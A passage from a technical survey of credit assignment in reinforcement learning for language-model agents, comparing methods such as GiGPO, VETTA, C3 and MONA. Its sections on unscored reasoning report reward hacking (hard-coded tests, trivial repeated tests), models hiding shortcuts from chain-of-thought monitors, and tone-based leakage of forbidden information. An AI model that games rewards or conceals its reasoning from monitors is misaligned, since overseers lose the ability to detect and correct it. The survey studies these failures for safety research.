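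Results on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, are better evidence for giving each reward at the turn that earned it. Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained with PPO solved 38.3% of test puzzles with an outcome reward, 50.8% with all rewards merged at the end, and 65.6% with rewards at each turn. The last two runs used the same kinds of reward and differed mainly in when the rewards were given. All the published rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests a test of 128 puzzles and a standard error of about four points.

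A judge can misread a turn, and it requires an extra model call. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) take the reward from the environment instead. Their agent practices talking to a simulated dementia patient with a distress level from 0 to 3, and a turn that lowers it from 3 to 1 earns a reward of 2. They rank this reward against those of other rollouts at the same turn number. This requires no branching, but by that turn the patients being compared may be in quite different states.

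### GiGPO: states that recur

GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization; Feng and colleagues, 2025) finds rollouts that happened to pass through the same state. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes GiGPO as combining the usual comparison of whole rollouts with a comparison of actions at repeated environment states.

Suppose that three of four rollouts on the throne question send the same first query and get the same passages. Their second queries differ, and two of the three end in a right answer. Subtracting the mean reward of these three rollouts from each one's reward gives the second queries +0.33, +0.33 and −0.67. The fourth rollout began with a different query, so it is left out. The reasoning before the shared passages may differ between the three rollouts, which makes the baseline less precise, but they are still compared at the same point in the search.

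The comparison needs no extra rollouts, but it requires states to recur, which is common in a small simulated world and rare on the open web.

Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO succeeded on 86.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 67.4% of WebShop tasks, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% for GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, its success rates were 90.2% and 75.2%, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. Chen and colleagues got mixed results when they ran both methods on Sokoban. When only success earned a reward, GiGPO solved 63.8% of boards and GRPO solved 28.7%. With additional rewards for moving boxes onto targets, GiGPO solved fewer boards than GRPO, 47.7% compared with 60.9%.

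### VETTA: a level for each turn and adjustments within it

VETTA, the October 2026 method of Chen and colleagues, trains a value function with two outputs. One predicts the return before each response, and the other predicts it before each token. From these predictions PPO's usual procedure computes an advantage for the turn and one for every token in it. If turn $k$ has $L_k$ tokens, token $j$ gets

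$$A_{k,j}=A^{\text{turn}}_k+\alpha\Big(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j}-\frac{1}{L_k}\sum_{i=1}^{L_k}A^{\text{tok}}_{k,i}\Big).$$

The part in parentheses averages to zero over the response. The turn's advantage therefore sets the average credit per token, and the token values only redistribute credit among the response's tokens. These averages exclude text from the environment.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to look at a book under a desk lamp. It went to a desk (advantage 1.494), picked up the book (2.348) and used the lamp (1.875), earning a reward of 10 for success. The next table shows four words from the last two actions, with $\alpha=1$.

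| Word | Turn | Turn's level | Adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take | 2 | 2.348 | +0.180 | 2.528 |
| from | 2 | 2.348 | −0.695 | 1.653 |
| desklamp | 3 | 1.875 | +0.421 | 2.296 |
| 1 (the lamp's number) | 3 | 1.875 | +0.441 | 2.316 |

The update makes all four words more likely, "from" less strongly than the others.

It is tempting to read the adjustments as each word's contribution, but they are something else. VETTA doesn't discount at the token level, so a token's advantage is the return from its turn onward minus the value predicted just before the token. Every token in the response has the same return, and centering cancels it. What remains is the response's average prediction minus the prediction at that token:

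$$A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j}-\frac{1}{L_k}\sum_{i}A^{\text{tok}}_{k,i}=\frac{1}{L_k}\sum_{i}V_{k,i}-V_{k,j}.$$

"Desklamp" got +0.421 because the value function's prediction just before the word was 0.421 lower than its average prediction over the response. The actual outcome affects the adjustment only through what the value function has learned. Over many rollouts, $V_{k,j}$ acts as a baseline, while the average includes predictions made after the token, so the adjustment tends to favor tokens that raise later predictions. This helps if those predictions are accurate.

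Chen and colleagues compared ways of combining the two advantages on 500 WebShop tasks with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Advantage used for the policy | Values the critic learned | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | Turn | 68.0 |
| Token | Token | 44.8 |
| Turn | Both | 59.8 |
| Token | Both | 67.4 |
| Turn plus token, not centered | Both | 55.0 |
| Turn plus token, centered | Both | 72.8 |

Centering clearly helped in these runs. The fairest comparison for the full method is the first row, a turn-level method with its own critic, which it beats by 4.8 points. That lead depends on $\alpha=3$. In a separate test, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 3 increased WebShop success from 59.7% to 73.8% but reduced ALFWorld success from 91.9% to 79.8%. The main results use the better setting for each benchmark.

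With the 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA reached 95.5% on ALFWorld, compared with 94.3% for Turn-PPO, which estimates one advantage per turn. On WebShop, VETTA reached 76.0% and GiGPO 75.2%. The next table gives success rates on Sokoban with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO | PPO with token values | Turn-PPO | VETTA |
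|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, reward for success only | 28.7 | 63.8 | 35.4 | 78.1 | 84.9 |
| Sokoban, additional rewards | 60.9 | 47.7 | 29.2 | 78.7 | 80.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 38.1 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 50.7 | 52.2 |

Most of the improvement over GRPO comes from estimating values turn by turn. The adjustments within turns add at most 1.5 to 6.8 points, and some of that gain may come from VETTA's different critic. This critic keeps only the first two of the network's 28 or 36 blocks. On ALFWorld and WebShop, it took about 90% less time than a full-depth critic and gave higher success rates.

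### Reasoning tokens and action tokens

Actions are a small part of what an agent writes. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (May 2026), He, Zhu and colleagues counted tokens in eight combinations of task and model before training. They found that actions made up between 2.6% and 15.3% of the tokens, and reasoning made up the rest. They argue that giving every token equal credit therefore wrongly directs most of the update to reasoning.

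Their evidence is a correlation from running a three-billion-parameter model on Sokoban with 16 rollouts per puzzle. They measured how much the rewards varied and each token's "energy" under a frozen copy of the model. Energy is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, and it roughly rises with uncertainty. The variation in rewards correlated at 0.54 with average energy on action tokens and at about zero with average energy on reasoning tokens.

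This shows that uncertainty about actions is associated with uncertain results in one task with one model, but not that the reasoning matters less. In the throne example, the model writes before its second query that it needs to find the heir apparent of Elizabeth II. That sentence almost determines the query, so the model makes the real choice in its reasoning. The exact policy gradient gives the reasoning and the query the same reward.

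ActFocus, the method He and colleagues derive from the finding, multiplies the loss by 0.1 on reasoning tokens and by 1 to 1.5 on action tokens, with larger weights for higher-energy actions. It then divides by the sum of the weights. If 96% of the tokens are reasoning, a reasoning token ends up with about 0.7 times its ordinary weight and an action token with about 8.6 times, so the method mainly amplifies actions.

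The next table shows success rates with the larger model He and colleagues tried on each task, first with uniform weights and then with ActFocus. In FrozenLake, the model crosses a slippery grid, and in WebShop, only purchases that match the request count as successes. The final columns show the rates at the end of training.

| Task | PPO, final (%) | GRPO, final (%) | GRPO, best checkpoint (%) |
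|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 26.2 → 37.5 | 0.0 → 23.2 | 17.8 → 23.2 |
| FrozenLake | 16.6 → 27.0 | 12.5 → 6.8 | 26.2 → 19.1 |
| Sudoku (4×4) | 81.2 → 95.7 | 15.8 → 79.5 | 70.9 → 80.9 |
| WebShop | 22.7 → 36.7 | 14.1 → 51.6 | 44.9 → 51.6 |

With PPO, ActFocus also won on all four tasks with smaller models. Its large final gains with GRPO come mostly from runs that collapsed under uniform weights, as the last column shows. On FrozenLake, it made GRPO worse. The 36.7% for WebShop is somewhat uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives a peak of 30.5% for the same configuration.

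Removing the reasoning from the loss, by giving it a weight of zero, eventually made WebShop training collapse. A weight of 0.3 worked best there. He and colleagues explain that shopping requires the model to keep improving how it rewrites queries and compares products. On Sokoban, the best weight was 0.1. The right amount of credit for reasoning seems to depend on how much the model still has to learn about it.

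### When different models write the stages

Two models could share the task, with a researcher model running the two searches and writing notes, and a writer model using the notes to answer. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a move toward dividing work this way, but reports that most projects still train a single planner connected to tools because training the whole system is impractical.

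Let the researcher, with parameters $\theta_1$, write the notes $z$, and let the writer, with parameters $\theta_2$, write the answer $a$. If both train on the final reward $R$, their gradients are

$$\nabla_{\theta_1}J=\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_{\theta_1}(z\mid x)\right],\qquad \nabla_{\theta_2}J=\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla_{\theta_2}\log\pi_{\theta_2}(a\mid x,z)\right].$$

Each model is part of the other's environment, and each gradient is correct on average, so a shared final reward is enough in principle. It also works in practice when there are few stages, many rollouts, and a final result that depends noticeably on each stage's output.

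A shared average works less well as a baseline when one stage benefits from the other's work. Comparing the writer's answers with that average gives them credit for good notes and blame for poor ones, however well the writer uses the notes. A baseline that depends on the notes removes this noise, as with descriptions and answers.

The researcher can also get as much reward for poor notes as for good ones if the writer already knows that Charles is next in line. The same happens with poor descriptions of an image when the model can guess the answer. The solution is again to train on questions that the writer can't answer without the notes.

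### Leave-one-out credit and Shapley values

One way to divide the result is to remove a stage and see how much the success rate falls. This is leave-one-out credit. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, instead adds the stages one at a time and averages a stage's contribution over all possible orders. With two stages, the researcher's Shapley value is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[v(1)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(1,2)-v(2)\big],$$

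where $v$ is the success rate with the listed stages present. The researcher alone might submit its notes as the answer. The table assumes that the system never succeeds with neither stage.

| Situation | Researcher alone | Writer alone | Both | Leave-one-out credit | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds something | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.25 and 0.55 |
| Neither works alone | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
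| Either is enough | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 and 0 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

Shapley values always add up to exactly the result, whereas leave-one-out credits can add up to more or less. A stage that never contributes gets a Shapley value of zero. Shapley values take a lot of computation, since $n$ stages have $2^n$ combinations.

Dividing credit fairly for past success does not always give a good training signal. Suppose the writer alone succeeds 50% of the time and the researcher can write two kinds of notes. Notes that state an answer succeed 50% of the time alone and 70% with the writer. Notes that quote evidence never succeed alone but succeed 80% of the time with the writer. The evidence is better for the team, and it gets more leave-one-out credit (0.3 against 0.2). But the stated answer has the higher Shapley value (0.35 against 0.15), because half the weight in that value is on how well the notes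 do without the writer.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), or CCPO, uses leave-one-out comparisons to discourage free-riding. In a chain of two models, it subtracts the reward the second model earns without the first model's message. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object that this comparison measures the value of having the first model at all. They prove that it shifts the credit of every possible message at that point by the same amount, and that more rollouts don't remove the shift.

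That objection matters for comparing one model's credit with another's, but it is weaker for training. The reward without the message doesn't depend on what the message contains, so it is an ordinary baseline, and subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged before any normalization. The baseline may be noisy, though. If the writer rarely succeeds alone, nearly every successful message gets a large positive credit, and failed messages are barely penalized.

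### C3: replacing one message

C3, the method in *The Trace Is the State*, replaces a message instead of removing it. It restores the text up to one model's turn, samples several alternative messages for that turn, and has the other models finish the task from each one. An alternative's credit is its average reward minus the average reward of the others, which is RLOO applied to a single message.

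With the researcher and the writer, the method could sample two sets of notes and four answers to each. If three answers succeed after the first set and one after the second, the first set gets +0.5 and the second −0.5. The answers to the first set form their own group, in which each right answer gets +0.33 and the wrong one −1, so the writer isn't rewarded just for receiving good notes. The eight results take ten messages, compared with 16 for eight separate runs.

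The credit is unbiased if the saved text contains everything that affects what follows. The saved text must therefore include tool results and memory, or the method must resample them from the right distribution. Chen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by testing C3 on mathematics, where each model reads only the problem, fixed instructions and earlier messages.

In the main experiment, one Qwen3-4B model wrote a plan and a second role wrote the solution. Each problem had eight rollouts, with a limit of 512 tokens. MAGRPO gives both roles the same normalized final reward, and MAPPO uses a learned critic. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs.

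| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 3.3 | 95.3 | 92.9 |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 5.3 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 8.0 | 96.3 | 93.4 |

C3's lead over the shared reward is large on MATH-500 and almost zero on CMATH and GSM8K, where all three methods solve nearly all of the school problems. On AIME, the difference is less than one question out of 30. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and a single training run per method, C3 gained 2.3 points over the starting model across four benchmarks, and MAPPO gained 1.2. C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO. MAGRPO became unstable late in its run.

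Chen and colleagues compared C3's credit with a reference built from 16 new continuations of each message. With four continuations, C3's ranking of the alternatives had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. The correlation was 0.29 for a critic trained on the same rollouts.

These figures are for a team of two. To test longer chains, the researchers sampled four alternatives for the first message, continued each four times, and checked whether two halves of the continuations ranked the alternatives similarly. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 with two models, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. From the shortest chain to the longest, the noise roughly doubled, but the variance of the true differences between the alternatives changed much more, falling to about a twenty-fifth of its former value. The first model in the chain of ten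 only reads the problem for the others, and hardly anything it might plausibly write changes the answer.

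## Leaving part of the output unrewarded

The methods so far try to give each part of an output its proper share of the reward. Sometimes developers deliberately prevent a reward from training part of the output. Many score the final output but not the reasoning. Less often, they score every step but prevent the rewards for later steps from training earlier ones.

### Judging only the final output

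Training still changes unscored reasoning, because the reward for the answer also applies to the reasoning tokens. But this reward is a function $R(x,a)$ of the prompt $x$ and answer $a$, instead of a function $R(x,z,a)$ that also depends on the reasoning $z$. Two rollouts with the same prompt and answer therefore receive the same reward, even if their reasoning differs.

One practical advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance what useful reasoning looks like, which even experts can get wrong. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) describes a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and recognized as brilliant only after the game. A process reward based on expert opinion would have discouraged it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved greatly on AIME problems without any reward for sound reasoning. Using an answer checker also avoids the need for a trained step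 scorer, which the model could exploit.

The other reason is oversight, since developers read a model's reasoning, or have another model read it, to find out how it reached its result. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning) reports that GPT-4o could detect cheating by a stronger model, o3-mini, in programming tasks. Reading the reasoning can be far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs. But if training penalizes whatever the monitor finds, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by writing less about it. The blogger Zvi therefore argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehavior.

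A simplified model shows how such a penalty can work at first and fail later. Suppose a real solution to a programming task passes the tests 40% of the time, while a shortcut, such as hard-coding the expected outputs, always passes. At the start, 50% of attempts are real solutions, 45% are shortcuts that the reasoning mentions, and 5% are shortcuts that it does not mention. The reward is 1 for passing, minus 1 if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. Each round of training multiplies the probability of each behavior by $e$ to the power of its expected reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The table gives the percentage of attempts that show each behavior.

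| Rounds | Real solution | Open shortcut | Silent shortcut | All shortcuts | All shortcuts without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 58 | 23 | 19 | 42 | 77 |
| 4 | 44 | 8 | 48 | 56 | 92 |
| 6 | 21 | 2 | 77 | 79 | 97 |

The penalty has reduced cheating after two rounds, but after six, most attempts are shortcuts, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would catch about one in fifty of them. Without the penalty there is even more cheating, but nine in ten shortcuts still appear in the reasoning, so a developer would notice the problem and could repair the tests. *CoT Monitoring* found a similar early benefit. Adding the monitor to the reward produced more capable and better-aligned agents under light optimization, but with enough optimization, according to Zvi's summary, models learned to hide their intentions.

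Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning too, and give it as an example of why Google does not penalize reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during this small run, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

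### Reasoning graded by mistake

Anthropic reported a larger accident in the April 2026 risk update for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Its policy is not to train against monitors that read the reasoning, but a technical error gave reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected tasks were computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reward came from a preference model, which scores responses as a person might, so the way the reasoning was written could have raised or lowered a response's score. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

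Anthropic does not know whether the error changed the model's reasoning much, but thinks it plausible that it somewhat affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a secret side task, the success rate in attempts with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The rise can't be traced to the error, because Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had the same error in training and Mythos Preview differs from earlier models in many other ways.

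*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, counts this as the third such incident. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning to the grader in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, and graders could see Claude Opus 4's reasoning because the company's priorities were unclear. Redwood Research suggests inspecting the exact input to the reward function in 100 random episodes. This would miss an error that affects 8% of episodes only 0.02% of the time, but it would catch one that affects 0.01% of episodes only about 1% of the time. Redwood Research also suggests changing the reasoning in a finished rollout, keeping everything else the same, and computing the reward again. If the reward changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, it depends on the reasoning. A program can run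 this check on many rollouts. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report apparently discussed the subject again, since Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives it its own heading.

Hiding the reasoning from the grader does not completely protect it. Because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, training the model to sound acceptable in its answers can also change how it reasons. Redwood Research suspects that this effect matters more for the Claude models than the accidents do, because the models do not sharply separate reasoning from answers. No experiment has compared the two effects. Anthropic identifies another way the reasoning can be affected. Early in training, the model imitates transcripts from older models, and the oldest of those models had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

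### The case for rewarding sound reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and an outcome reward reinforces both. Uesato and colleagues found that these flawed solutions were much rarer when a scorer guided training and chose among the solutions. The reasoning may be the most useful part of the response for a student or a mathematician, so a developer has good reason to score it.

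Unscored reasoning is also an imperfect record. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate picture of how it reasons. For Mythos Preview, it claims only that if information does not appear legibly in the reasoning, the model is probably not using the text to work through it step by step. In one test, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not lower its performance on mathematics problems, so the model evidently did not need any information hidden in the original wording to solve them.

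The effect of scoring a model's reasoning depends on what the score measures. If the model is rewarded for reading the third bar of a chart correctly, its answer can be checked against the data, and it gains nothing by hiding the number. But a model penalized for mentioning a shortcut can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Developers who want both a checked explanation and an honest record of the reasoning could have the model write the explanation in its final output, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does with its proofs and self-assessments, and leave the earlier reasoning ungraded. Training on the explanation could still change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

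Developers can instead drop the outcome reward. After early internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic added training tasks that penalize behavior such as gaining unauthorized privileges or deleting things to clean up. These tasks don't reward finishing the job, because such a reward would favor doing the same things more covertly.

### MONA: approval in place of later rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an early step on every reward that follows it. This is a problem if the step can influence how a later reward is measured. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish single-step reward hacking from multi-step reward hacking, in which getting the high reward requires at least two steps. Multi-step hacking can be hard to spot because each step may look harmless.

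Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each step only on the rewards given for that step:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{u}\left[r^I(s_i,u)+r^A(s_i,u)\right].$$

Here $u$ is an action in state $s_i$, $r^I$ is its immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimization is short-sighted, but the approval is not. For an output with two parts, the gradient becomes

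$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r_z+r^A_z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+r_a\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)\right].$$

This leaves out the term in which $r_a$ trains $z$, so training favors a $z$ that makes $r_a$ easier to earn only if the overseer approves of that $z$. In practice, Farquhar and colleagues split each rollout into single-step episodes and run an ordinary policy-gradient update on them.

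Process rewards alone do not have this effect, because if training still adds up later rewards, a model can learn steps that look good individually but set up a later trick. Approval replaces those later rewards, so its errors change what the model learns, whereas potential-based shaping keeps them, so the best policy stays the same even if the potential is bad.

### Writing the tests and the code

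The main example is a two-step programming task. Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a problem and writes ten tests for it, then writes code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model grades the tests. A test scores 1 if its input is valid and its expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these is true, and 0 otherwise. The grade doesn't depend on how well the tests cover the problem, and it counts a tenth as much as the code reward. The code reward is the fraction of the model's own tests that the code passes, minus 0.002 per character. Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA with the same rewards, using ten random seeds for each.

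Suppose the model could write ten varied tests or repeat one trivial test ten times, all of them valid and correct. Both sets earn 0.1 after weighting. Suppose also that the code would pass 80% of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones. Ignoring the length penalty, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the varied set with 0.9 and the trivial set with 1.1, so it favors the trivial set. MONA credits both with 0.1.

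After 300 to 400 training steps, both models made fewer obvious mistakes. After about 500, the ordinary model was repeating trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the input unchanged. The correct program calls a sorting function, which takes eight more characters and so lowers the reward by 0.016. Later the ordinary model settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. The MONA model sorted the list. It earned less measured reward overall but did better on separate, high-quality tests that neither model saw in training. It had also tried trivial tests during training but did not learn to rely on them.

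The result shows that blocking one path of credit can be enough, since nothing else differed between the methods. However, the setting was designed to make the trick available. The researchers also told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because otherwise it solved such problems too well to improve. They suspect that this prompt affected what the model explored.

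MONA does not prevent cheating within one step. When writing the code, the model could hard-code the expected output for each test input and still earn the code reward. A step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge. If a long piece of reasoning and its answer form a single step, MONA does not protect against cheating within it.

### Approval must not come from outcomes

An obvious way to compute approval for a step is to let a model continue from it and measure how well the model does, as the resampling methods do. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on invented loan applications. The model first summarized an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The decision labeled correct in the data matched nationality every time but cash flow only 70% of the time. The reward was +1 for a correct decision and −1 for an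 incorrect one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this limit. The summaries never named a nationality, but their tone became more negative for one nationality than for the other. MONA reached roughly 0.4, and changing the nationality in an application did not affect its decisions. But when the approval was based on the decisions a frozen model made from the summary, the difference in tone returned even with MONA. In that setup, the summary was still trained on an outcome, though not on the model's own later reward.

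The overseer should therefore give approval as a forecast, without seeing what the action led to. The overseer can be a person, a reward model or another language model. Farquhar and colleagues consider stronger forecasters, such as a prediction market, but traders could notice the biased tone and predict a high reward without saying why. MONA also leaves the model with an incentive to mislead the overseer.

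In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality in the summary. The model still conveyed nationality through tone. The researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The penalty was evidently not needed to produce the hidden signal, so outcome-only training, which removes penalties from intermediate text, does not guarantee that the text will be candid.

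### What MONA can cost

The earlier choice between two chart descriptions illustrates this drawback. Under MONA with no approval, the brief description earns more because its process reward is 0.2 higher, although the detailed one leads to a right answer far more often. If the overseer adds a forecast of each description's success rate to its reward, the detailed one earns more whenever its forecast is more than 0.2 higher. The true success rates differ by 0.7, so even a rough forecast would be enough.

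In theory, MONA's policy is optimal if approval equals the best policy's value function, and at least as good as an expert if approval equals that expert's value function. MONA performs worse when a good step looks bad to everyone who might approve it, as AlphaGo's move did. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to find such moves rarely, if ever.

A compromise is to train each step on rewards from the next few steps. In a small grid world, an agent was meant to push one box into a hole, but it could block a camera with one box and then collect rewards for two boxes. Longer horizons made this trick more common. With noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though some horizons still gave good performance without the trick. A developer with a poor overseer therefore can't shorten the horizon as much without hurting performance.

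The evidence is limited to such small settings. In another experiment, where two agents bid in auctions, ordinary reinforcement learning never settled into the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent, so the methods ended up with the same behavior. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, because the possible harm was still limited and developers could monitor for reward hacking and fix it. They proposed it for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and no monitor is reliable enough to catch them.

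## Whether finer credit improves training

Many of the methods so far not only change how credit is assigned but also sample extra continuations, consult a judge or check part of the output against reference data, any of which could improve training even with uniform credit. To show that finer credit works, a researcher needs evidence that the credit given to a step matches the step's effect on the result, and separate evidence that this credit improved training. Both are needed because a judge with inaccurate scores may still help if it mostly favors good behavior, and accurate credit may add little if ordinary training already averages out the noise.

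### Credit as the effect of an intervention

Zhang's survey, which covers 69 papers in its July 2026 version, treats credit as a causal effect. Measuring it requires an action, something to replace the action with, and a fixed rule for what happens afterwards. For an action $u$ in state $s$, the definition can be written as

$$C(u)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,\operatorname{do}(u)]-\mathbb{E}_{u'\sim q}\big[\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,\operatorname{do}(u')]\big].$$

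Here "do" means the experimenter makes the model take the action, rather than selecting attempts in which it happened to take it. The replacement $u'$ comes from a reference distribution $q$. If $q$ is the model's own policy, $C(u)$ is the ordinary advantage. A different reference, such as leaving the step out, can give the same step a different credit.

The state must include everything that affects the outcome, such as an agent's environment. A program that can restore this state can run both actions from it many times. The difference in average reward is then an unbiased estimate of $C(u)$, because the two sets of runs differ only in the action. Zhang distinguishes this from three kinds of evidence that can be useful in training but support weaker claims about causes: logged attempts analyzed under explicit assumptions, a model's guess at what would have happened, and scores that only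 predict success.

Without restoration, the text, the action and the reward may not be enough to determine even whether the credit is positive or negative, because a hidden state can influence both the action and the result. Suppose a coding agent either submits a program at once or tests it first. The agent has seen how complicated the program is, but the log doesn't include this information, so two explanations fit the log equally well.

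| Situation | Chance that the agent submits at once (%) | Success after submitting at once (%) | Success after testing first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log, and the explanation that complexity is irrelevant | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| The explanation that complexity matters: simple half of the programs | 90 | 65 | 85 |
| The explanation that complexity matters: complicated half | 10 | 15 | 35 |

If an agent's log shows a 60% success rate when it submits a program at once and 40% when it tests first, there are two possible explanations. If the program's complexity is irrelevant, testing lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points. If complexity matters, testing could instead raise the success rate by 20 points, from 65% to 85% on simple programs and from 15% to 35% on complicated ones. The log would look the same if 90% of the programs submitted at once were simple and 90% of those tested were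 complicated, because the success rates would be $0.9\times65+0.1\times15=60\%$ and $0.1\times85+0.9\times35=40\%$. More logged attempts would never distinguish the two explanations, but restoring the same state and trying both actions from it would.

This problem arises only if the agent acts on something that the record omits. In ordinary training, the record contains every token the model read, and the model samples its next token based on that text alone. Hidden conditions in the environment can affect the choice of token only through that text, so their effects average out over many rollouts. The policy gradient therefore doesn't need restored states. The risk is greater for methods that summarize the history or treat attempts as comparable because part of their state matches.

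### Replay noise

When the whole task is text, a program can feed the beginning of an output back into the model to restore the state, but this may not restore it exactly. Matteson (2026) tested this method in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*. As a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key–value cache. Feeding the text back in recomputes these results in differently shaped batches, so the hardware adds the same numbers in a different order and rounds them differently. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then diverges.

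Matteson measured the effect on GSM8K problems, at tokens where the model had nearly chosen another token. Credit was the difference in success rate between continuations from the chosen token and continuations from the runner-up. Each measurement was made three times with the same random seeds, twice from the stored cache and once after feeding the text back in. The two measurements from the cache should agree, so their disagreement rate is a noise floor, and only disagreement above it is evidence that feeding the text back in makes a difference.

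In the main experiment, with four continuations from each token, 33.8% of the credits changed sign or moved to or from zero after the program fed the text back in, compared with a floor of 15.1%. Complete reversals between positive and negative were much rarer, at 3.9% compared with a floor of 1.1%. When Matteson used GPU code whose rounding doesn't depend on the batch, all three measurements agreed exactly.

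These errors matter less for training than for studies that claim to have found the decisive tokens in an output. They averaged close to zero, and four continuations already give a very noisy estimate. When Matteson selected the tokens with large measured effects, the selections from the cache and from re-fed text shared 68% of their combined tokens, while two selections from the cache shared 84%.

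Sampling noise can make credit estimates wrong even with perfect replay. *ForkGRPO* (2026) measured this for diffusion language models, which generate text by refining it over several passes. The sign of a segment's credit matched that of a 32-continuation reference 74.4% of the time with two continuations per point, and 92.3% of the time with eight. The smaller samples were drawn from the same 32 continuations, so agreement with an independent reference would probably be lower.

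### What 42 papers reported

Zhang also checked the full text of 42 papers for the information a reader would need to judge their claims.

| Evidence | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Comparison with credit for the whole attempt | 40 yes, 2 no |
| Same model, data and budget | 19 fully, 21 partly, 2 not applicable |
| Experiment isolating the credit component | 39 yes, 3 no |
| Added cost of credit assignment | 21 a direct figure, 2 an indirect figure, 12 only a description, 6 nothing, 1 not applicable |
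| Uncertainty | 10 repeated training, 7 repeated only the evaluation, 1 resampled the evaluation results, 1 gave only a significance test, 2 unclear, 21 nothing |

Nearly all the papers tried to isolate the credit component, but fewer than half fully matched the model, data and budget. Removing a credit component often removes its extra continuations too, so the usual experiment can't rule out that the extra computation produced the gain. Training the same method again may also give a better or worse model, and repeating only the evaluation doesn't measure that variation. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning and nine of the 27 on agents and groups of models repeated their training.

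The 42 papers are not a random sample, and Zhang warns against applying the counts to all 69. The counts describe what papers report, so a missing error bar doesn't mean that a method fails. Zhang removed an earlier table of reported gains because the experiments differ too much to rank the methods by it.

### The case for uniform credit

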